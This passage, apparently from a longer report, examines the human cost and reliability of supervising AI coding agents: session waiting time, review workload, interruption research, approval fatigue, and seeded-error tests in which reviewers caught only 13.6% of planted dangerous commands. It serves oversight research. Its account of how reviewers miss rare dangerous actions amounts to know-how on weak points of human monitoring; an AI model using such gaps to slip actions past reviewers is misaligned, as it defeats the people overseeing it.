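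A ratio of six to one does limit how much supervision is possible. Even if employees did nothing else all week, they could give each agent hour an average of only ten minutes of attention, or just over three minutes in the research organisation. The real averages must be lower because people also attend meetings and do their own work, although many probably work more than 40 hours a week.

The report's other striking figure is that agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions waiting for a person, though press accounts differ on the wording. The Fortune article *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives it as 80% of elapsed session time, but its summary line for search engines gives it as 80% of "session delays". If an agent works for 70 minutes of a 100-minute session and is idle for 30, then 80% of the delays is only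 24 minutes, or 24% of the session.

Elapsed time is almost certainly the right reading. The Korean summary, *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) and the Chinese news article *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (华尔街见闻) all use it. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) also concludes from the report that agents spend more time waiting for people than working.

These waiting hours measure the agents' time, not hours of human work. Someone with five sessions open for eight hours, each waiting 80% of the time, accumulates 32 hours of waiting. Nights could inflate the figure further. If an agent works from five to six in the evening and gets its next instruction at nine the next morning, it has waited for 94% of the session with nobody supervising it. It is unclear from accounts of the report whether the 80% excludes waits of over 30 minutes, as the agent hours do. If it does, nights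 have little effect on it.

The figure supports the report's claim that human attention limits how much the agents get done, whether or not nights are counted. But Hochstein notes that the report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The business may lose nothing when an agent waits two hours while its user finishes something more valuable.

Employees have responded by doing more of what the report calls "meta-work": writing reusable instructions, planning and reviewing the work of other agents, and building dashboards to monitor them. Meta-work rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Infrastructure teams had the highest share, at 29%. The number of written standing instructions for agents grew from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year, according to Dominguez.

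Much of this is shared set-up time that a team has to spread across its tasks. The 22% is not the share of working time that employees spend supervising, because it counts all sessions equally, whatever their length, and leaves out ordinary checking of an agent's answers. It also depends on an automatic classifier that judged 2,000 one-line summaries of chats, which often contain little information. The rise is large enough that it is probably real, but the percentages are rough.

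### How long it would take to read everything

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in interactive sessions. They converted tokens, the chunks of text that language models process, into reading time by assuming 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. At that speed, a person reads 15,000 words, or 20,000 tokens, in an hour. Hochstein gives the resulting hours for four groups, and multiplying them by 20,000 gives the number of tokens.

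| Group | Reading time per week | Share of a 40-hour week | Tokens per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours | 30% | 240,000 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours | 65% | 520,000 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 hours | 108% | 860,000 |
| Engineering and research | 424 hours | 1,060% | 8,480,000 |

For marketing, 12 hours of reading at 250 words per minute comes to 180,000 words, or 240,000 tokens at 0.75 words per token. For engineering and research, 424 hours at the same rate comes to 6.36 million words, or 8.48 million tokens. An engineer who read for all 168 hours of a week would get through only about 40% of that.

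Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions from Claude Code users in general. A typical session had about four turns, with an average of 2,400 words of output per turn, which makes roughly 9,600 words per session, or 38 minutes of reading. At that rate, the marketing figure corresponds to about 19 sessions a week, which is plausible, but the engineering figure corresponds to more than 660, or over 130 every working day. Engineers at Anthropic probably run much longer sessions than the average user, and their total may include text from subagents that no one was meant to read.

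Nobody needs to read everything an agent writes. An agent may write a function three times before it works, and only the last version needs a review. An engineer with ten hours a week for reading could cover 2.4% of the 424 hours of reading, which could be enough if it included every final change.

But reviewing also involves more than reading. People read code more slowly than ordinary prose, and a reviewer may have to run the program or look up a figure in its source. A lawyer can read a one-page clause in two minutes and then spend an hour checking whether it conflicts with the rest of the contract. The estimate therefore overstates how much text people must read and understates how long each page takes to check. It gives the volume of agent output in familiar units, but a team that needs to know its review time has to measure it directly.

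### The illustrative team's hours

For most teams, the practical approach is to count events in the log and use a few days of recordings or diaries to estimate the minutes each kind of event takes. The team should use the mean rather than the median, because only the mean gives the right total when multiplied by the count. If nine corrections take 10 minutes each and a tenth correction takes 210, the mean is 30 minutes and the median is 10, so using the median would give a total of 100 minutes instead of 300.

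Suppose the four-person team did this and arrived at the following invented figures.

| Event | Per task | Minutes each | Minutes per task | Hours per day (40 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.3 |
| Request | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4.0 |
| Intervention | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Review | 1 | 15 | 15 | 10.0 |
| Correction | 0.3 | 30 | 9 | 6.0 |
| **Total** | | | **37** | **24.7** |

Supervision takes 24.7 of the team's 32 working hours, not counting time to recover from interruptions. Each person has about 1.8 hours a day left for everything else. The agents save the team time only if an average task would have taken more than 37 minutes by hand.

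Requests are by far the most frequent event, but they take less than half as much time as reviews. A measurement error would also matter most for reviews. If people read the agents' changes in a separate editor and the log captured only 5 of the 15 minutes, supervision would appear to take 18 hours a day, and the team might decide it could take on more tasks. If reviews actually took 26 minutes, the total would reach 48 minutes per task and fill the whole working day.

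## Measuring mental load and the cost of interruptions

The illustrative team's total of 24.7 hours gives every minute of supervision equal weight, although a minute spent checking payment code is more tiring than one spent checking a page footer. Six two-minute requests take twelve minutes to answer, but someone who answers them one at a time over a morning, rather than in a row, also has to get back into other work six times. A team therefore needs to measure mental load and estimate how long people take to recover from interruptions.

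### The NASA Task Load Index

The standard tool for measuring mental load is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. People normally fill it in after a task, according to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), which proposes forecasting the scores beforehand. The version in *GazeAgent* (2026), a study of AI glasses, has six questions, each rated from 0 to 100 in steps of five. The ratings below are an invented example of one person's morning supervising agents.

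| Scale | What it asks | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking the work took | 70 |
| Physical demand | How much physical exertion it took | 5 |
| Temporal demand | How rushed the person felt | 50 |
| Performance | How well it went, from 0 (perfect) to 100 (failure) | 30 |
| Effort | How hard the person had to work to do that well | 60 |
| Frustration | How stressed, irritated or discouraged the person felt | 55 |

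The raw score is the mean of the six ratings, here 45. The original procedure also weights the ratings. The person goes through all 15 pairs of scales and picks the scale in each pair that contributed more to the workload. Each scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it, divided by 15. If this person picked mental demand five times, effort four, frustration three, temporal demand two and performance once, the weighted score would be 59. Many studies skip the weighting, so a team should state which score it reports.

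A study that reports a mental load score should also state the scale. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) reports an average of 11.87 on a 21-point scale for its more demanding interface. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026) reports 32.54 for manual control of a robotic arm, evidently out of 100, so the smaller number represents the heavier load.

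Physical demand hardly varies at a desk, so including it in the mean makes changes in the other ratings harder to see. If this person's mental demand rose from 70 to 100, the raw score would rise by only five points. Mental demand and frustration are therefore worth reporting separately. The questionnaire works well for comparing the same people under two ways of working, with each person filling it in at the end of each half-day. Filling it in after every request would add interruptions.

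### Secondary tasks and physiological measures

Ratings depend on what people noticed and remember. A secondary-task test looks at performance instead: people do two things at once, and the researcher measures how much worse they do. In the robotic-arm study, 16 people placed objects with and without a monitoring job on the side. The score is the *dual-task cost*:

*Dual-task cost* = (*time with monitoring* − *time without*) ÷ *time without* × 100%

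When someone supervises an agent, the timed task can be the supervisor's own work. If writing a test plan takes 40 minutes alone and 50 minutes with an agent running, the dual-task cost is 25%. The extra ten minutes include any time spent answering the agent, so a team that already counts requests must subtract that time to avoid counting it twice. People can also protect their own work by neglecting the agent, so the test has to measure how well they supervised too. This method requires matched tasks and a controlled trial, so it works well for choosing between two interfaces but poorly for tracking an ordinary week.

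Physiological measures, such as brain activity, pupil size and heart rate, track mental load from moment to moment without requiring the person to answer questions. Researchers usually turn the signal into an index and compare it with the same person's baseline. In *The Vibe Paradox*, Schutz, Choudhuri and Qiao (2026) used EEG, which records electrical activity at the scalp, and found that developers had a higher cognitive load when working with an agent than with non-agentic AI. The developers also remained indifferent to the outcome, even on their own projects, while their trust in AI rose. High load is therefore not a sign of careful oversight. The equipment and analysis limit this method to research for now, and a team of four would learn more from the questionnaire.

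### What an interruption does

Suppose a developer is halfway through rewriting a function when an agent asks whether it may delete a test file.

1. The developer notices the request but has not yet turned to it. In this short gap, the *interruption lag*, they can still fix in mind what they were about to do.
2. They switch to the agent's task and work out what it was doing and why it wants to delete the file.
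3. While they decide, their memory of the function fades.
4. They return and use whatever is on the screen, such as a half-written line, to recall their goal. This is the resumption lag.
5. They carry on, with a raised risk of skipping or repeating a step.

Switching is harder with several agents because the developer must also work out which one needs input. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran agents in parallel, most often three at a time. They missed requests for input and struggled to recover context after interruptions. When 16 developers tried a dashboard that showed which agents needed attention, they reported less effort tracking agents and less context switching, but their sense of control did not improve significantly.

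*Task Interruption* (Altmann and Trafton, 2004) measured the resumption lag directly. Ninety-six students played a planning game in which they sent tanks on missions with limited fuel and ammunition. Ten times in each 20-minute block, the computer replaced the game with a radar task for 30 to 45 seconds. The first click after the game returned took 3.8 seconds, compared with 1.9 seconds between clicks in normal play.

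At that rate, 30 interruptions would take less than a minute of a person's day. But a click is not necessarily a useful step, and a developer may have to reread a page of code before typing anything. The experiment is good evidence that the lag exists but weak evidence of how long it lasts in office work. In *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis found that longer and more demanding interruptions lengthen the lag, though they tested no interruptions longer than a minute.

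Altmann and Trafton also varied how much warning students got before an interruption. With eight seconds' warning, students who could still see the game resumed faster than students whose screen went blank. With two or four seconds, seeing the game made no difference. The combined result across all the warning times just missed statistical significance, so this is only a weak argument for letting people finish a thought before a request takes over the screen.

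The evidence on errors is stronger. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick had 300 students repeat a seven-step procedure in a fixed order, using the letters of the word UNRAVEL as a reminder, and occasionally interrupted them to type a short code. Interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled the rate of steps done out of order, and interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled it. The students performed the individual steps as accurately as before, but they lost their place. A one-click approval can take about as long, so a reviewer working through a checklist could skip an item because of a request that adds almost nothing to the team's hours.

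### Faster work and more stress

*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) tested a task closer to office life. Forty-eight people, mostly German university students, played a personnel manager back from holiday and answered three batches of 12 emails. During two of the batches, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged about every two minutes with a question, either about personnel matters or about something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to buy for a party. After each batch, participants rated their workload on 20-point scales adapted from NASA-TLX.

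| Average | No interruptions | Same topic | Different topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Mental workload | 10.0 | 10.8 | 11.5 |
| Stress | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Time pressure | 11.0 | 12.7 | 12.2 |
| Effort | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

The times exclude the minutes spent on the supervisor's questions but include any recovery afterwards. Participants still finished the emails about 10% sooner when someone kept interrupting them, with no significant change in errors. Estimating recovery time from these figures would give a negative number. Mark and colleagues suggest that people sped up, and wrote slightly less, to make up for the time they expected to lose. The faster work came with more stress, frustration and effort.

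This is the best reason to collect ratings as well as minutes, but it does not show that interruptions are harmless to output. A 30-word email is easy to pick up again, and the participants kept up the pace for only about 20 minutes per batch. The experiment did not test whether they could have done so all day, or when interrupted halfway through writing a function.

### Where the 23 minutes come from

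People often claim that recovering from an interruption takes 23 minutes. UC Irvine's *Brain-Based Tips For Sharpening Your Focus*, which relays a Forbes article, credits Gloria Mark with discovering that people need over 23 minutes "to fully regain focus". The number comes from a field study that predates *The Cost of Interrupted Work* and does not appear in that paper. Mark summarized the field study in her 2008 slides, *The Challenges of Multitasking*, and described it in an interview with Gallup.

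Observers followed 36 office workers for about three days each and timed their activities to the second. When people were interrupted, they returned to the original work on the same day 81.9% of the time, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds. They worked on about two other topics in between.

The study therefore measured how long people stayed away from a project. A developer might take a phone call, answer some email, help a colleague and reopen the code 23 minutes later, then need 30 seconds to find their place. Only those 30 seconds are resumption lag, for which Mark gives no figure. The workers caused about 44% of the interruptions themselves.

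Using 23 minutes as a recovery time also gives absurd results. Each member of the illustrative team receives 30 requests in eight hours, or one every 16 minutes, so they would never recover from any of them. The figure does reflect lost time that the resumption lag leaves out. A person who stops to answer an agent may then check their messages, and so stay away from their work much longer than the request required.

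### Waiting a minute for an agent

An agent can divide a person's attention without prompting them for input. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily, then watched 16 people build small web tools or generate video clips. The median wait for the agent was 76 seconds. Participants left the agent's browser tab in 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of the waiting time in other tabs. Several kept checking back because the agent might finish, stall or need input at any moment, so they were monitoring two things at once.

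The accounting rule counts recovery time only when a request interrupts other work, so it misses this burden. A dual-task test or a workload questionnaire could detect it.

Pu and colleagues also tested a side panel called Sidecar, in which users could discuss the running task and see choices the agent had made. With the panel, participants left the tab in only 7 of 63 waits. Their median rating for fragmented attention fell from 6 to 3 on a seven-point scale, but their rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5. Some of the extra thinking was welcome because it helped people notice gaps in their instructions, but some went into working out what the panel's suggestions meant. Whether a team judges the panel a success could therefore depend on whether it measures tab switches or mental demand. Participants used the panel for about 15 minutes, so either effect could fade with practice.

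### The "brain fry" survey

In March 2026, researchers from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside named the strain of working with AI "brain fry" in a *Harvard Business Review* article. According to BCG's announcement of the article, *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026), they surveyed 1,488 US workers at large companies. The survey asked AI users whether they had ever experienced mental fatigue from using, interacting with or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% said yes.

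In *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026), workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those whose use required less. Among workers with brain fry, 34% intended to quit, compared with 25% of those without it.

Workers reported their own level of oversight. Rogelberg's example of high oversight is reading and interpreting text from a language model, and the example of low oversight is an agent that completes administrative tasks. The 14% therefore compares closely supervised AI work with lightly supervised AI work, whatever the tool. It does not estimate how much mental effort agents add.

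The survey also cannot establish that oversight caused the fatigue, because everyone answered it only once. Lawyers and engineers with difficult jobs may have more AI output to check and also be more tired for other reasons. Workers who are already exhausted may find the same checking more of a strain and report more of it. The brain fry question adds to the problem because it relies on respondents' own judgment that AI was the cause. BCG's announcement states that brain fry "can increase employee errors", but the data support the weaker wording in another BCG summary, which says that the use of AI tools "may be causing" the exhaustion.

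A company could test the causal claim on its own staff by randomly choosing, for each week, whether agents' requests arrive immediately or only at two fixed times a day, then comparing NASA-TLX scores.

### When an agent should ask

An agent that holds back every request may waste time or stall because it lacks a fact it needs. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) treats the choice of when to ask as an optimization problem. In the model, several agents share one person, and each agent lacks one fact, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. In each period, an agent can search existing records for the fact or do work that does not depend on it. It can also send the person a question. In each period, the person is available with probability *a* and answers at most one question. While a question is pending, the agent can keep working or searching, and it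 withdraws the question if it finds the answer.

The fact is in the records with probability *p*. If it is there, each search finds it with probability *α*. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

*q*(*k*) = *pα*(1 − *α*)^*k* ÷ [1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)^*k*]

This chance falls with each failed search, because each one makes it more likely that the records do not contain the fact. With *p* = 0.6 and *α* = 0.5, it is 30% for the first search, 21% for the second and 4% for the fifth.

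The best policy minimizes the total expected cost. Each unfinished task costs *w* per period, each search costs *c*, each question costs *κ* for the interruption, and each answer costs *η* for the person's time. An agent with no other work to do should search until a certain number of attempts have failed, then ask. That number rises with the cost of interrupting. With *w* = *η* = 1, *c* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.5, the agent should ask at once if *κ* is 1.5 or less, but only after three failures if *κ* is 8. Once it has asked, it should go on searching while the person is away as long as

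*q*(*k*) × (*η* + *w*/*a*) > *c*

The left side is the chance of success multiplied by what success saves: the person's answer and an average wait of 1/*a* periods.

An agent that still has other work to do should often ask earlier, even though it needs the answer less urgently. It can work while it waits, whereas searching would take time away from that work. In one of the paper's examples, the fact has a 50% chance of being in the records, and a single search shows whether it is there. An agent with nothing else to do should search first, and the person answers half the time. An agent with one more unit of work should ask immediately, and the person answers 75% of the time. Letting agents withdraw questions can also increase the number of answers people give while lowering the total cost. A drop in requests therefore doesn't prove that agents are using people's attention better.

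Which task the person should answer first depends on all the tasks waiting. Suppose task A is urgent but its missing fact is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its missing fact probably isn't. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, it becomes better to answer B first and let A's agent search the records, because the agent will probably find the fact and leave the person free for the third task.

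Exact solutions become impractical with many tasks, so Wang and colleagues propose an approximation. It adds up the cost of each task alone, then adds a "price of shared attention" for every pair, which is the extra cost when two tasks share one person. On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its cost was within 0.07% of the optimum on average, 18% lower than always asking, and 29% lower than searching once before asking.

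Most of that gain comes from deciding well, for each agent, whether to search or ask the person. A policy that did this but ignored the competition for the person's attention was only 1.24% above the optimum. Coordination mattered more with 48 tasks, saving 12%. In a trial with real language-model agents choosing suppliers, it saved 11% when the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, though the trial used only ten sets of tasks and the result varied widely. It saved nothing when searching was expensive but the person was always available.

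In the model, every answer is correct and agents never act on a guess, though real agents often do. The penalty for an interruption, *κ*, is also the same whether the person is idle or deep in a review. The simulations set *κ* to 0.1 and the penalty for an answer, *η*, to 0.5. If getting back to work takes longer than answering, *κ* should be larger than *η*, and agents should search more before they ask.

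### The illustrative team's recovery time

Suppose a person on the illustrative team needs 3 minutes to get back into their earlier task after answering each request. This figure, like the team's others, is invented. A real team could estimate it from screen recordings by timing the gap between the end of an answer and the next useful step in the earlier task, then subtracting the person's usual pause between steps.

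Recovering from three requests per task adds 9 minutes, which raises the burden from 37 to 46 minutes a task and from 24.7 to 30.7 hours a day. The four people have 1.3 hours a day left between them, or 20 minutes each. They spend six hours a day on recovery, more than the four hours they spend answering the requests.

If people answered requests in groups of three, there would be 40 interruptions a day instead of 120. Recovery would take two hours, and the burden would fall to 40 minutes a task, or 26.7 hours a day. The agents would wait longer for answers, which matters little if they have other work to do.

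The calculation assumes that every request interrupts other work. For this team, that work is usually supervision, because briefing, answering, reviewing and correcting already fill 77% of the day. Many requests would arrive while a person was halfway through checking another agent's work. Three minutes may cover the time it takes to find the right line again, but not the consequences of a defect that the reviewer skipped.

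## Testing whether reviewers still catch errors

If the illustrative team's reviewers skimmed each delivery in 5 minutes instead of 15, the burden would fall from 46 minutes a task to 36, even though the agents were no better. Workload ratings would probably improve too. To find out whether the saving came from weaker oversight, the team has to measure the detection rate, the share of real errors or dangerous actions that reviewers catch.

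### Why an approval rate is not enough

The share of permission prompts that people approve, which the log already records, doesn't by itself show whether they are paying attention. If an agent sends 1,000 prompts, 10 of them for dangerous commands, and users reject 30, the approval rate is 97% whether those 30 include all the dangerous commands or none.

| Share of dangerous commands caught | Dangerous commands rejected | Safe commands rejected | Dangerous commands approved | Approval rate |
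|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 10 | 97% |
| 13.6% | 1.4 | 28.6 | 8.6 | 97% |
| All | 10 | 20 | 0 | 97% |

A perfect reviewer, who rejected the 10 dangerous commands and nothing else, would approve 99%.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click through without reading. It adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are clearly still reading some of what the agent shows them. But the difference between these rates is weak evidence of how carefully users read commands. A user may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, and unsatisfactory plans are surely much more common than dangerous commands.

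The steps people take to avoid prompts are better evidence of approval fatigue. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run any code. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. The 97% excludes actions that ran this way, because nobody saw a prompt for them.

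*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than trust in the agent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of 290 user reports about agents and files. In 80 of those, the user had allowed all actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the file contains, which even an alert reviewer can't judge from the prompt.

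A team can't assume that someone who reads code carefully also reads approval prompts carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, which was not a significant difference. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%). These results are self-reported, and an approval without close review may still be correct, but the findings are a good reason to test approvals and code reviews separately.

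### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and d′

A detection rate can also mislead, because a reviewer who rejected everything would score 100%. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, therefore uses two rates. The *hit rate*, *H*, is the same as the detection rate: the share of bad items the reviewer rejects. The *false-alarm rate*, *F*, is the share of good items the reviewer rejects.

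In the theory, each item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. The amount varies from item to item, but is higher on average for bad items. The reviewer rejects an item when the evidence passes a threshold, called the *criterion*. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is the reviewer's *sensitivity*:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A proportion of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1. The criterion is *c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] ÷ 2, and a higher value means the reviewer needs more evidence before rejecting anything.

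In the middle row of the example, *H* is 13.6% and *F* is 28.6 out of 990, or 2.9%. This gives *d′* = −1.10 − (−1.90) = 0.80, and *c* = 1.50. With the same detection rate, if the reviewers had also rejected 13.6% of the safe commands, *d′* would be 0, meaning that they could not tell safe commands from unsafe ones. If they had rejected only 0.1% of the safe commands, *d′* would be 2.0.

Problems with sensitivity and problems with criterion need different remedies. Urging the reviewers with a *d′* of 0.80 to be more suspicious might raise their detection rate to 50%, but they would then reject 21% of the safe commands. To catch more dangerous commands without rejecting more safe ones, they would need prompts that show the danger more clearly, or more time or knowledge. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to language models acting as overseers, points out that a single accuracy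 score can't separate better judgement from greater suspicion. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a similar argument about people who work with AI advice.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured both rates. In one group, 34 people without software backgrounds approved or refused each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the tasks. The participants refused 59.6% of the unrequested actions and 5.9% of the required ones, which gives a *d′* of about 1.8.

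### Long watches and rare errors

Research on vigilance began because British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why. In his best-known test, people watched a clock hand for occasional irregular movements. They detected a smaller share of these movements as time went on, which was the first laboratory evidence of the vigilance decrement.

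*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed Mackworth's experiments. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance, while urging people to pay attention had no effect. Reminding staff to review carefully is therefore unlikely to help much. The telephone call result also suggests that an interruption, despite its drawbacks, can sometimes restore a reviewer's attention.

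Psychologists still disagree about what declines. People may become less able to tell targets from everything else (lower sensitivity), demand more evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion), or stop looking for a while. Klein and Feltmate find frequent evidence of a stricter criterion, but the evidence for lower sensitivity remains in dispute. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) gives one reason for the dispute. A stricter criterion should lower both hits and false alarms, but in many experiments false alarms are so rare from the start that they cannot fall further. Only hits fall, which looks like lower sensitivity. Permission prompts may have the same problem, since users reject only about 3% of them.

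Approving prompts also differs from watching radar because the person must respond to every item. It is closer to a laboratory task in which people press a key for almost everything they see and must hold back for a rare target. Skinner and Giesbrecht note that performance on such tasks seems to depend partly on the ability to stop a habitual response. If approval fatigue is partly a habit of pressing "yes", requiring a different action for high-stakes prompts might help more than a break.

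People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people search images for a target such as a weapon in a bag. When researchers make targets rare, the share that people miss can rise from 10% to between 30% and 40%, mainly because people need stronger evidence before they report a target. Professional radiologists and airport screeners show the same pattern. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target was reduced from 50% to 1%.

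As an agent improves, its errors become rarer, and a reviewer may miss a larger share of those that remain. Suppose errors fall from 10 in 100 deliveries to 2, while the reviewer's miss rate rises from 10% to 40%. The agent then makes 80% fewer errors, but the number the reviewer misses falls only 20%, from 1 to 0.8 per 100 deliveries.

### How to run a seeded-error test

A team can calculate reviewers' detection rate with a seeded-error test, because it adds the errors itself and knows how many there are. It can't calculate the rate from ordinary work, because nobody knows how many errors the reviewers missed. Airports run seeded-error tests every day, using software that inserts stored X-ray images of weapons and bombs into images of passengers' bags. Many countries require these tests.

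The planted errors must resemble those the agent makes. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that the fake threat images shown to airport screeners sometimes look artificial, which could make the system less effective. Reviewers may learn to spot fakes instead of real errors. A software team can draw its planted errors from past corrections and near misses. It should include both easy and hard ones, because the choice of errors can determine the result. In Yan's study, only 12% of participants refused an unrequested call to the airport, but 79% refused a public post saying that the user was travelling. The team should also check that a colleague with unlimited time can find each error from what the reviewer sees, since otherwise a miss reflects a problem with the display rather than the reviewer.

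The team should choose at random when each error appears and who receives it. If errors always came on Friday afternoons, the team couldn't separate the effects of fatigue from those of the particular errors, and staff would soon notice the pattern. The errors should also be rare, since people catch more errors when they expect more of them. Adding 17 dangerous commands to the 1,000 prompts in the earlier example would almost triple the number of dangerous ones, so the measured detection rate would probably be too high. Yan's 59.6% may be too high for the same reason, because 7 of the 18 actions went beyond the tasks.

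Keeping errors rare makes the test slow. For a detection rate *p* measured with *n* errors, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*]

If the illustrative team seeds two of its 120 daily requests, it will have 40 results after a month of 20 working days. A detection rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. After five months, with 200 results, the margin would be about 7 points. Seeding one request a day would give only 20 results a month and a margin of 22 points. The true uncertainty is somewhat greater than these margins because all the results come from the same four people. Even if reviewers caught all of 30 seeded errors, their true miss rate could be as high as 10%.

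When a reviewer rejects something that the team did not seed, a colleague checks whether the rejection was justified. Unjustified rejections count as false alarms. With small numbers, a rate may be exactly 0% or 100%, which makes *z* infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each count before calculating the rates.

Seeded errors should not be able to do harm. A permission prompt can show a dangerous command that won't run even if the reviewer approves it. A seeded defect in code should go into a separate copy or carry a hidden tag that stops the change from being released. The team also needs a list of all seeded errors so it can remove the ones nobody catches.

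Reviewers should know that they will be tested, but not when. Afterwards, they should hear the results, including any error they missed and what would have revealed it. This debriefing is fair and probably useful, but it also changes what the next test measures. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report a tumour. A team that discusses only missed errors could make its reviewers too ready to report errors, so it should discuss false alarms as well. If managers use the scores to judge individuals, reviewers also have a reason to reject anything that looks like a test.

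Seeding errors measures how well reviewers detect them, but it may not do much to improve detection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the tendency to miss rare targets as stubborn. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, in one series of experiments, the only change that helped was adding short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms. In breast screening, adding known cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image.

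### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest seeded-error test of agent supervision so far. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it.

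Testers rejected only 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated check blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers rejected about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

With a sample this large, the margin of error is about two percentage points, so testers like these probably catch between 12% and 16% of dangerous commands. How well this rate applies to other people is less certain. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if the command ran. A developer whose own files were at risk might read more carefully and would know which folders mattered. But the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. Even if developers at work caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss 59%.

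Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so we can't calculate their sensitivity (*d′*). If they rejected 3% of safe prompts, as users do in production, their *d′* would be about 0.8. If they rejected 13.6% of safe prompts, the same share as for dangerous ones, it would be 0, meaning they couldn't tell the two apart. The automated check's catch rate on the same sessions is also hard to interpret, because the article gives no false-alarm rate for it and a check that blocked everything would catch 100%.

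The fall from 17% to 5% looks like approval fatigue and is the most direct evidence of it. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so they may be more common in the late group. Long sessions may also involve different tasks. Placing the dangerous command at random would deal with most of these problems, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did this or how many testers were in each group. Fatigue probably explains some of the decline, but how much is uncertain.

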